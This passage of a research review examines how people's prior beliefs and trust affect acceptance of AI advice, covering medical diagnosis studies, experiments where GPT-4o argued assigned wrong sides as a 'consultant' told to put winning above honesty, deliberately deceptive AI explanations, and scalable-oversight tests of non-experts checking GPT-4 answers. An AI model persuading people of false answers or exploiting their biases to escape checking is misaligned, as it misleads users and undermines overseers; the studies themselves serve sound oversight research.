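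But that slope also falls if people move further toward the AI whatever it recommends. They apparently did, since average reliance across all 560 assessments rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure (p = .005). The researchers didn't repeat their comparison of weights separately for timed and untimed images, so the experiment shows that hurried pathologists relied more on the AI, but not that their preference for advice matching their first judgment changed. *What's the Difference?* cites a similar result from another experiment, in which people given 25 seconds to decide disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people given 10 seconds.

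### When the AI and the user share a mistake

Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes false confirmation from two errors that occur when a clinician and an AI disagree. In a "true conflict" error, the clinician is wrong and doesn't follow the AI's correct advice. In a "false conflict" error, the clinician is right at first but follows the AI's wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Rosenbacke had medical professionals assess the risk of recurring ear infections. False confirmations made up two thirds of all errors, and almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed.

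This is a practical problem, but it doesn't prove that the physicians were biased. If an AI contradicts a physician's mistake, the physician has a chance to correct it, but if the AI repeats the mistake, even a fair-minded physician has little reason to look again. The number of false confirmations depends heavily on how often the AI and its user make the same mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI that made humanlike errors than with an equally accurate AI that made other kinds.

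A more recent study of ear disease, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), tested a real AI that was usually right. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79.2% of these assessments. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and 31.7% of those where they rejected it. Professors accepted contrary advice less often than senior residents (65.8% against 84.0%), which resembles the skepticism of the self-described experts in the triage study. But none of these groups kept their first judgment most of the time.

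In 46 assessments, clinicians changed a correct first diagnosis to an incorrect final one, even though the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis in 33 of them. Something other than the AI's diagnosis must have changed the clinicians' minds in those 33.

Clinicians in these studies could treat the AI as a separate opinion, but people who use a chatbot often tell it what they think before asking, which can make its agreement much weaker evidence that they are right. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomized trial of ways for clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses, checked for this effect in 58 cases. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it gave its opinion first and 48% when it gave a second opinion. A clinician who mistakes such a reply for independent confirmation will become too sure of her diagnosis, even if she would weigh a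 truly independent opinion sensibly.

### Does agreement raise confidence more than disagreement lowers it?

Participants in Rosbach and colleagues' study were more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own first estimate. *What's the Difference?* later reported a larger test of this effect. In that test, 81 people, most of them under 35, tried to diagnose patients from short descriptions of symptoms. They chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then heard a recommendation with a two- or three-sentence reason. Afterward, they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

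The researchers simulated the AI by writing all its recommendations in advance, and each participant heard four that confirmed their choice and four that contradicted it. The researchers were not medical professionals and did not judge which diagnoses were correct, so the experiment can't show whether people followed wrong advice more than right advice.

| | AI confirmed first choice | AI contradicted first choice |
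|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

People who defer to any AI would keep their diagnosis when the AI agrees and change it when the AI disagrees, so automation bias alone could explain the first row. *What's the Difference?* bases its case for confirmation bias mainly on the second row, because people equally sensitive to agreement and disagreement should have lost about as much confidence when the AI contradicted them as they gained when it agreed.

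The average change of −0.09 combines trials where participants kept their diagnosis with trials where they switched, though. In the 176 contradicted trials where they kept it, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the other 148, they switched, and their confidence in the new diagnosis was 0.24 points higher than their earlier confidence in the original one. Participants who switched did not rate their remaining confidence in the original diagnosis.

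If participants who changed their diagnosis had lost about 1.7 points of confidence in their original one, the average loss across all contradicted trials would have been 0.96 points, the same as the average gain after confirmation. A drop of that size is plausible for people who had just changed their minds. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only trials in which participants kept their first choice, the difference between confirmation and contradiction remained, but this left out the participants whom the contradiction had affected most.

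The response times fit the idea that people check advice less when it matches their first judgment. They also fit the simpler explanation that people have nothing left to decide when the advice repeats their own diagnosis.

The study mainly tested whether a humanlike voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, would strengthen these effects compared with a flat, synthetic one. Participants found the humanlike voice more trustworthy, but it made no significant difference to any of the three outcomes. The estimates for confidence and response time were precise enough to make a large effect of voice unlikely. The estimate for changes of diagnosis was too imprecise to show this, because participants changed their minds in only 4 of the 324 trials in which the AI agreed with them.

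### Political beliefs and AI verdicts

People may care more about a political belief than about a guess at a stranger's symptoms. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments with 804 participants in total. The scenarios described organizations that used an AI to look for unusual patterns in their employees' decisions. In some, the AI flagged behavior that liberals tend to object to, such as a loan manager rejecting unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In others, it flagged behavior that conservatives tend to object to, such as a judge ruling unusually often against companies in pollution cases.

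Liu and Moore measured participants' political views instead of asking for a first verdict. In the first two experiments, participants rated whether the employee should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgment, and whether the AI was being fair. In the third, Liu and Moore asked whether the employee should be suspended during an investigation, split fairness into two questions, and measured attitudes to LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection directly. The table shows whether the match between the AI's verdict and participants' views had a clear effect on each rating.

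| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3, LGBTQ+ rights | Experiment 3, environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trust in the AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fairness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI was hypothetical, and the scenarios did not reveal whether the employees were actually prejudiced, so its advice was neither right nor wrong. Willingness to act gave the most consistent results, but it is the hardest rating to interpret. A participant who cares about discrimination against gay couples may want an investigation because the possible offense seems serious to her, whatever she thinks of the AI. The trust ratings measure opinions of the AI more directly, but their results were mixed. An exploratory analysis of the third experiment found an effect on every rating when it used general political position instead of attitudes to the two issues.

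Liu and Moore controlled for participants' general attitudes to AI, so the effects of political views weren't just due to some people liking the technology more. In the third experiment, a positive attitude to AI influenced trust and fairness at least as much as the political match did, but had no clear influence on willingness to act.

The researchers had also predicted a stronger effect among conservatives than liberals, but the result was the opposite in the first two experiments. Their model for the first experiment implies that a participant had to be about two standard deviations more conservative than average to be equally willing to act on both kinds of verdict. However, only about a fifth of participants in the samples were to the right of the political midpoint, so the estimates for conservatives are based on fewer people.

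### Advice that shares a user's gender bias

Beliefs that people don't state, and may not even notice, can affect their decisions. Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, tested whether people rely more on AI advice that shares their gender bias. They recruited 280 laypeople. Half judged whether applicants were eligible for credit, and half judged whether offenders would reoffend within two years. For each of ten profiles, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

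The researchers trained real models to make the recommendations. In the credit task, they selected profiles on which the AI was right 80% of the time, so participants saw some wrong advice. One version of the AI accepted 60% of men and 20% of women, while the other accepted 40% of each.

Zipperling and colleagues used two measures of how closely a participant's first decisions matched the AI's. The first compared the participant's acceptance rates for men and for women with the AI's rates. The second compared only the gender gap, the difference between those two rates. Participants whose acceptance rates were closer to the AI's overrode fewer of its recommendations in both tasks. A closer match in the gender gap had no significant effect on overriding in either task.

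These results can differ because a participant can match the AI's gender gap and still disagree with it on several profiles. Suppose the AI accepts three of five men and one of five women, while a participant accepts all five men and three of the women. Both have a gender gap of 40 percentage points, but the participant accepts four more people, so the two must disagree on at least four of the ten profiles before she sees any advice. Participants whose acceptance rates are closer to the AI's will often start with fewer disagreements, so they have fewer recommendations to override, even if they treat every recommendation the same way.

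Zipperling and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users will probably override a fair AI if its biases don't match theirs. Their data don't support this well, because the measure that isolates gender bias is the one that had no significant effect on overriding. The researchers also didn't analyze right and wrong recommendations separately, so their results can't show whether participants were more likely to follow a mistake that fitted their bias.

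The results for perceived fairness are a little stronger. In both tasks, participants rated the AI as fairer when its acceptance rates were closer to their own. In the reoffending task, they also rated it as fairer when its gender gap was closer to theirs. Explaining which features most affected the AI's output made no difference to these ratings. The explanations increased overriding in the credit task but had no significant effect on it in the reoffending task.

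### Does working with an AI change the bias?

Most of these experiments show people a single verdict on each case, but chatbot users can ask follow-up questions. Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) presented preliminary results on this kind of repeated use in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* at ICIS 2025, an information systems conference. They studied whether people favored information that agreed with their beliefs, and whether using generative AI or getting guidance on how to prompt it affected this tendency.

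Participants showed strong and persistent confirmation bias in their overall beliefs, and neither using the AI nor the guidance changed it significantly. The AI itself identified credible information better than the human groups did. These results do not show that working with an AI makes confirmation bias worse or better. They are only indirect evidence about wrong advice, because the study tested whether AI changes people's bias, not whether people accept the AI's mistakes more readily when those mistakes match what they already believe.

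Li, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Improving Quality or Catering to Users?*, came closer to testing amplification. They examined how people respond to language model output when it does or doesn't match their expectations, and when the quality of the information is high or low. In their study, matching output increased trust when quality was low and decreased it when quality was high. But they measured how much people said they trusted the output, and people could trust a poor answer more because it agreed with them and still not act on it.

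## Does a match with prior belief hide the flaws in an AI's argument?

Unlike most experiments on AI advice, the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues gave its judges an argument to check, which the AI developed over three rounds. Agreeing with the AI seemed to make the judges worse at telling right arguments from wrong ones, but chance or what they already knew could explain this.

### An AI that argues for an assigned side

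Researchers call this kind of test consultancy. One AI, the consultant, tries to persuade a human judge of a single answer. It argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues write that Michael and colleagues used consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The researchers took claims from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles, and kept 121 on which a wrong answer would look plausible and people's existing views might matter. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than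 surgical masks. Another was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus.

In each session, the judge first said whether a claim was true or false and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for its assigned side, and the judge wrote questions or criticisms in reply. After three rounds, the judge answered again. A session took about 11 minutes, and the judges completed 448 sessions, an average of 6.6 each.

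The consultant could cite sources, which included misinformation when it argued for the wrong side, but the judge could not open them. Its instructions included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Consultants on the right and wrong sides persuaded people in similar ways, most often by presenting conflicting evidence, so judges could not rely on style to spot a dishonest one.

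A judge's general view of COVID-19 was a weak predictor of her first answer to a particular claim. Mainstream judges' first answers were right in 63.4% of sessions and skeptics' in 59.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone can trust vaccines and still not know whether men produce more antibodies. The acceptance rates below are based on whether the consultant's position matched the judge's first answer, which may have been a firm belief or little more than a guess.

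### How much did agreement matter?

In the overall acceptance rates given earlier, congruence raised acceptance of wrong arguments by about 30 points and of right ones by about 15. Those rates also show how well judges separated right consultants from wrong ones. Judges whose first answer the consultant had opposed sided with a right consultant 24 points more often than with a wrong one. When it had backed their first answer, the gap was only about 9 points. The pattern holds in both belief groups:

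| Judges | Consultant's position | Backed the first answer | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Right | 91.2% | 77.5% |
| Mainstream | Wrong | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Mainstream | Gap between right and wrong | 0.5 points | 17.0 points |
| Skeptical | Right | 88.1% | 72.1% |
| Skeptical | Wrong | 72.3% | 39.1% |
| Skeptical | Gap between right and wrong | 15.8 points | 33.0 points |

Mainstream judges ended on the consultant's side in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for skeptics. But in both groups, the gap between how often judges sided with right and wrong consultants was about 17 points narrower when the consultant had backed the judge's first answer, which left almost no gap among mainstream judges.

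A judge who turns against a congruent argument has to give up her own answer too, so turning against it is the clearest sign that she has found a flaw. Judges did this in 17 of the 90 sessions (19%) in which a wrong consultant backed them, and in 14 of the 135 (10%) in which a right consultant did. Almost all of the difference came from skeptics. Mainstream judges turned against a wrong consultant that backed them in 4 of 43 sessions and a right one in 6 of 68, about 9% in both cases.

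Agreement with the consultant also made some judges more confident in their wrong answers. Mainstream judges started and ended wrong in 48 sessions. Most of these were false confirmations, since the consultant had argued for the judge's wrong answer in 39 of them. Judges' confidence rose by 20% on average across these sessions.

Across all the consultancy sessions, judges' confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right after they talked to the consultant. Their Brier score, which is 0 for someone who is always certain and always right and 0.25 for someone who always reports 50% confidence, rose from 0.266 to 0.335.

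### What else could explain the gap?

Congruence had a larger effect on wrong arguments, 30 points instead of 15, but this difference is uncertain. If all 448 sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to 31 points. The real interval is probably wider, because the same judges took part in several sessions.

Part of the difference may also come from using raw percentages, as in the syllogism experiments. On the signal-detection measure d′, judges still separated right from wrong less well when the consultant backed them (0.38) than when it opposed them (0.65), but this difference is about the size of its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

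A more serious problem is that, as raised earlier, judges who knew the answer may simply have been harder to persuade. Suppose no judge could spot a flaw in any argument. For any given claim, some judges know the answer and never change it. The others guess, then side with the consultant at a rate that depends only on whether it backed their guess. Judges were right at first in 61.4% of sessions, which is what would happen if 23% of first answers came from knowledge and the rest were coin flips.

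In this imaginary experiment, every judge who started out wrong was guessing. In the real experiment, judges who started out wrong ended up siding with the consultant 81.1% of the time when it agreed with them and 74.7% when it disagreed. If the guessers who started out right behaved the same way, 88% of all judges who started out right would side with a consultant that agreed with them, and 47% with one that disagreed. The real figures were 89.6% and 50.7%.

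So a group of judges who never evaluate the arguments could produce almost the same overall results, including the stronger effect of congruence on wrong arguments. The model fits less well within each belief group. It predicts that opposing consultants would talk 45% of mainstream judges and 49% of skeptics out of a right answer, but the actual figures were 60.5% and 39.1%. The model is therefore too simple to describe how the judges thought, but it shows that the acceptance rates alone can't establish that agreement hid flaws from them.

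Rahman and colleagues could not assign first answers at random. Judges probably started out wrong more often on difficult or misleading claims, and a wrong argument about such a claim may be harder for anyone to fault, whatever they believed beforehand. The study also had no group of judges who answered twice without talking to an AI. Some judges would have changed their answers anyway, particularly if they had guessed, so nobody can say how many changed because of the AI.

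### Disagreement protects only partly

In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge gave up the right answer in 71 of these sessions. Even if people examine arguments more closely when they dislike the conclusion, starting with the right answer did not reliably protect judges from a wrong consultant.

Confidence helped judges keep their right answers, but less than one might expect. Counting all consultants, whether they backed or opposed the judge, judges with a confidence of 40 or less lost 40.7% of their right answers, while those with a confidence above 70 lost 26.7%.

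Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently led judges to resist the consultant. In the 223 sessions where the consultant opposed the judge, judges resisted in 90 and switched to its side in 133. The switches corrected 62 wrong answers but made 71 right ones wrong, so accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. When the consultant agreed with the judge, 17 wrong answers became right and 14 right ones became wrong, so accuracy barely changed. The consultant's arguments therefore did more net harm when they opposed the judge's view.

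This partly results from the design. Judges started out right more often than not, so a consultant that opposed them was usually wrong. An AI that is right 95% of the time would mostly contradict people who were mistaken, so its disagreement would usually improve their answers. The AI's persuasiveness matters too. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and later models are much more capable. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

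People can lose confidence in right answers even on subjects where almost everyone is competent. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The benchmark's correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o generated an argument for this answer, that a bedroom is private and quiet, and one against it, that people in many households share bedrooms.

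Participants read an argument for an answer, an argument against it, or both, and then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues compared these ratings with those of other people who had not seen any argument.

| Average plausibility | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, correct answer | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
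| Social questions, wrong answer | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| General questions, correct answer | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| General questions, wrong answer | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

When the AI argued against a correct answer, that answer's rating fell by more than a point. On the social questions, a correct answer that the AI had argued against was rated slightly below a wrong answer that it had argued for. The arguments contained no new evidence, only circumstances that might make an answer more or less likely. Participants may have reasonably taken these circumstances into account, or they may have thought that the researchers wanted them to, so the drop doesn't measure only error. But it shows that knowing the answer didn't make people ignore a weak argument against it.

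Arguments for correct answers also slightly lowered the ratings of those answers, even though people already believed them. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, listeners may infer that it is merely plausible. An argument for something people already believe therefore doesn't always strengthen their belief.

### Explanations that fit what people already think

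Judges in a consultancy test decide whether a claim is true. An explanation can also change what people believe about how a subject works, and they may use that belief again later without the AI. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied these lasting changes in *Expl(AI)ned*, using an AI that showed how much each piece of information contributed to its prediction.

In one experiment, 153 experts from the German real estate industry said how much an apartment's city, its balcony and the local share of Green Party voters each raised or lowered its price per square meter. They then estimated the prices of eight other apartments. Some had no help, some saw an AI's price predictions, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Afterward, everyone repeated the first task without help.

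Experts who saw only the predictions changed their beliefs about each feature by 165 euros on average, about the same as those who had no help (166 euros). Those who also saw the explanations changed theirs by 299 euros.

The experts' final beliefs followed the AI's explanation more closely when it confirmed what they already believed. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it agreed with the expert about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. For each extra euro that the AI attributed to a feature, the expert's final belief was 0.47 euros higher if the explanation confirmed the original belief and 0.30 euros higher if it conflicted with it. For beliefs that the experts had been confident about, the figures were 0.45 and 0.15. For their other beliefs, the figures were 0.45 and 0.34, and the difference was not statistically significant.

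Bauer and colleagues plausibly conclude that confirmation bias comes mainly from confident beliefs, but they analyzed confident and less confident beliefs separately. The extra influence of confirming explanations was 0.30 for confident beliefs and 0.11 for less confident ones, and the standard errors are large enough that the two estimates may not really differ. An expert who is sure that balconies raise prices may also have good reason to distrust an explanation that balconies lower them. The explanations described what the AI had learned from price data, not whether its reasoning was sound, so this experiment doesn't show that experts missed flaws in that reasoning.

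The researchers' other experiment comes closer to that, because people made worse decisions after seeing explanations that supported their hunches. 607 laypeople decided whether to invest with borrowers, based on ten of each borrower's personal traits. They doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it if not. Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and then the original ten again without help. The experiment also varied whether the AI showed how much each trait had affected its prediction.

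The explanations showed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely. Participants already tended to believe this, and they gave both traits more weight after seeing the explanations, even once the AI was gone. They had also relied heavily on how agreeable a borrower was, which the AI treated as almost irrelevant. They gave this trait less weight while they could see the explanations but went back to relying on it afterward.

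| Share of decisions that maximized payoff | Alone | With AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The losses came largely from the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, participants who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, but participants who saw it singled out as a bad sign apparently counted it again and overruled a good prediction because one part of the explanation supported what they already suspected.

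It is less clear that the match with their hunches was the cause. The explanations also presented competitiveness and patience as the most important traits, and agreeableness as hardly mattering. People may find it easier to remember that something matters than that it doesn't. The real estate experiment is stronger evidence because it compared confirming and conflicting explanations across the same three features.

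### How belief can mislead the people who test explanations

Researchers often judge an explanation method by whether it helps people predict what a model will do. González and colleagues found that their participants seemed to predict a model's answers by answering the questions themselves, and showed that this habit can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

The researchers compared two ways of highlighting the ten words in a passage that mattered most to a reading-comprehension model's answer. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each word. Integrated gradients add up this sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one, which has theoretical advantages. Participants either predicted the model's answer or looked at highlights from two models and chose the better model. The researchers used the good model and the crude, rule-following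 one described earlier, plus a mediocre model that gave the expected answer less often than the good one.

| How often participants were right | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the good model's answers | 79% | 84% |
| Predicting the crude model's answers | 69% | 58% |
| Choosing between the good and crude models | 89% | 95% |
| Choosing between the good and mediocre models | 85% | 52% |

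Someone who tested only the good model, or compared it only with the crude one, would probably prefer integrated gradients, but the other two tests favor plain gradients by a wide margin. With integrated gradients, participants did no better than chance at choosing between the good and mediocre models, although the good one scored about 20 points higher on a standard measure of accuracy. In half of their comments on this comparison, they said the highlighted words were irrelevant.

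González and colleagues think participants found the easy tests easy because their prior beliefs let them tell which model behaved sensibly without studying the highlights closely. But the researchers did not ask participants about their beliefs, and instead used the correct answer as a stand-in for what people would expect. The crude model was also simpler than the others, and plain gradients may be better at revealing a simple rule. Even so, the reversal is a good reason to test explanations on models that behave in unexpected ways.

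In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) raise a similar worry about evaluators who use such highlights. They gave 136 people a question-answering task with an AI that was right only half the time. Participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations tended to do better.

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people check whether the highlighted words match their own sense of what is relevant, and they warn of an "explanation confirmation bias". This is their interpretation of the results, since the experiment varied the kind of explanation and whether the AI was right, but not whether the explanation matched what a participant believed. The AI was also wrong half the time, so people who distrusted it would probably do better whatever they thought of its explanations.

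### Do people notice bad logic?

A match with prior belief can hide a flaw only if people would otherwise have noticed it, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer avoided 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw an explanation by a language model avoided 47.5%. The people who saw explanations also agreed with more of the AI's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%).

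The LSAT may be an unusually good setting for spotting flaws. Its questions contain the information needed to answer them, so people can check an explanation against the text, and few people have strong opinions about the content. Rahman and colleagues' judges, by contrast, had to decide whether to believe the consultant's account of sources they couldn't see.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how people react to bad logic. In the study, 589 participants rated how true news headlines were, from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's verdict with or without an explanation. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers classified each one as logically valid or invalid.

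When the AI falsely claimed that a headline was true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was logically invalid (p = .02). This suggests some people noticed that the explanation didn't support the verdict. When the AI falsely claimed that a headline was false, invalid logic had no significant effect (p = .13). If anything, belief in the true headline tended to be lower with invalid logic, which would mean the deception worked slightly better.

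Participants also rated how much they knew about each topic. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. The effect was small, about 0.18 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge, and it did not appear when the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason. People who think they know a subject may not know much about it, and they can feel knowledgeable about a headline whether or not they believe it, so this result provides little evidence about congruence.

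Danry and colleagues collected most of the data needed to test whether people are worse at noticing bad logic when an AI's verdict matches their prior belief. They recorded what each participant thought of a headline before the AI gave its verdict, and they knew which explanations were logically invalid, so a reanalysis could make this comparison. The researchers did not report it, but they recommended that future studies examine how prior beliefs and their strength affect people's reactions to AI explanations.

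## What happens when the prior belief is that the AI is usually right?

Evaluators often have to judge AI answers on subjects they know little about. Someone who has never studied contract law has no prior belief about whether a particular contract is binding, but she may believe that the AI usually gets such questions right. Any answer it gives will seem probable to her before she reads the argument for it. Her belief may well be true, so acting on it isn't necessarily a mistake. But it makes the AI's wrong answers seem as probable as its right ones, so it doesn't help her find the wrong ones.

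This is a central difficulty for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people who knew less than an AI could catch its mistakes if they had time and internet access.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language.

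Participants first estimated how probable each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and gave their probabilities again. After that they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, and gave their probabilities a third time. The instructions described the AI as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Unlike the consultant in the COVID-19 study, GPT-4 argued for the answer it had picked.

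Some arguments were easy to check. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated a remark about crying at a funeral. GPT-4's argument was that one used the word for "cry" and the other the word for "scream", and a participant could look up both words. Arguments about the legal and surgical questions were harder to check, partly because the researchers had reworded those questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the exact text.

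Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. They did show some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. By the end, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer had grown by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. But after about 16 hours of research per person, participants without further help got 74% of the questions right, and they could have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

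Half of the participants also received research guidance, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73%, which was not significantly different. Among the 67 people in the first wave of the experiment, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%), but the 39 people in the second wave showed no such difference. The guidance did not make participants less inclined to move toward wrong answers, but it did make them move less toward right ones.

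Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

In written explanations of their reasoning, participants often said they had become surer because their research had turned up nothing against the AI. One person who had read up on a medical condition found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt almost certain of a wrong answer. Another couldn't make sense of a legal question and sided with the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

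### Was it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues think that reading GPT-4's answer led participants to believe it was probably correct, and that participants then became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. This would be a mistake, because a wrong answer can contain many true claims. For example, the law allows exceptions to the ban on hearsay evidence, but confirming this doesn't show that an exception applies in a particular case.

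However, failing to find an error can also be a good reason to become more confident. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. If a search exposes half of the 25 mistakes, about 88 answers remain, and 75 of those are right. Each remaining answer then has an 86% chance of being right, up from 75%. If the search exposes only one mistake in ten, the chance rises to just 77%.

Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers on average, which counts against sound updating. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) discusses a general result that new evidence, on average, makes people more confident in whatever is true if they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and correctly judge how strong each piece of evidence is. With only two possible answers, they should on average become less confident in a wrong one. In the example, someone whose search exposes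 half of the mistakes will drop those answers and be 86% confident in the rest of the wrong answers, so her average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to 43%.

This still doesn't establish confirmation bias, because overrating one's own research has the same effect. Suppose the searcher thinks she would find half of the mistakes but finds only one in ten. She will be 86% confident in nine out of ten wrong answers, and her average confidence in wrong answers will rise to 77%, even if she reads every page with an open mind. The experiment also included only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. If these were unusually misleading, careful researchers could have been misled by them even if they knew how well their searches usually work.

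A small comparison group gives some idea of whether people could have found GPT-4's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The top scorer answered 43 questions correctly, so they must have gotten at least 7 of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but probably not all.

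If a fifth of people can score that well alone, about 20 of the 106 should have too, but none did. GPT-4's answers may have raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong researchers' scores toward its own. Only ten people worked alone, and the researchers didn't assign them to that group at random, so this is weak evidence. But it's the experiment's best evidence that seeing the answer first made people worse at finding mistakes.

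### How to tell the explanations apart

Automation bias is a third possibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow incorrect automated advice: they overlook signs of error, or they regard the system as better than their own judgment. The participant who sided with the AI on the legal question did so for the second reason. But deferring was also a sensible bet for someone who couldn't work out the answer and knew the AI was usually right. It becomes a bias if she ignores evidence against the AI or becomes more confident than its record justifies.

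These explanations make different predictions, which experiments could test:

- If participants favor information that fits an answer they have already seen, the order should matter. Researchers could give everyone the same set of web pages and let half of them read the pages before the AI's answer. Sound updating should lead both groups to the same confidence, while confirmation bias should make those who saw the answer first more confident in it.
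- If participants trust machines too much, the label should matter. Researchers could present the same answers as coming from an AI or from a person with an identical record. Automation bias should make people discount contrary evidence more when they think the answer came from the AI.
- If participants overrate their research, their own predictions should show it. Researchers could ask how often they expect to find a mistake when there is one, and compare this with how often they do.

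Screen recordings from the experiment could also show whether participants looked for support for GPT-4's answer or for the alternative. Any focus on GPT-4's answer would be partly due to the researchers' instructions, though, because in the first wave they told people who finished early to spend the remaining time checking specific claims in that answer. They dropped this instruction in the second wave and offered $15 for each correct answer, but participants still became more confident in wrong answers.

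People don't always accept AI answers they can't check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting information for checking AI-generated answers. Explanations written by a language model led people to accept more answers, but the study speculates that participants preferred to reject an answer when they didn't have enough information to validate it fully. Recchia and colleagues had told their participants that the AI was mostly right, which may have made acceptance the natural choice when their research didn't settle the question.

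### Questioning the AI instead of searching

Recchia and colleagues first ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions on similar subjects with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Participants could question the model but not search the web. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got three of the four right. They also taught participants ways to cross-examine it, such as resetting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

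People were right 55% of the time before they talked to GPT-3.5 and 71% of the time afterward, but they still did significantly worse than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone, while the other half scored 69%, which was significantly worse. However, reading the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall compared with conversation alone.

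Participants were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 as a right one. Each person faced one question that the model got wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they went against the model on only about 18% of the questions it got right. Because right answers were three times as common, they still rejected more right answers (roughly 100) than wrong ones (72).

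In 20 of those 72 successes, participants needed little judgment because GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer during the conversation, although it had picked the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In 40 others, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. A model that made the same mistake consistently would be harder to catch this way.

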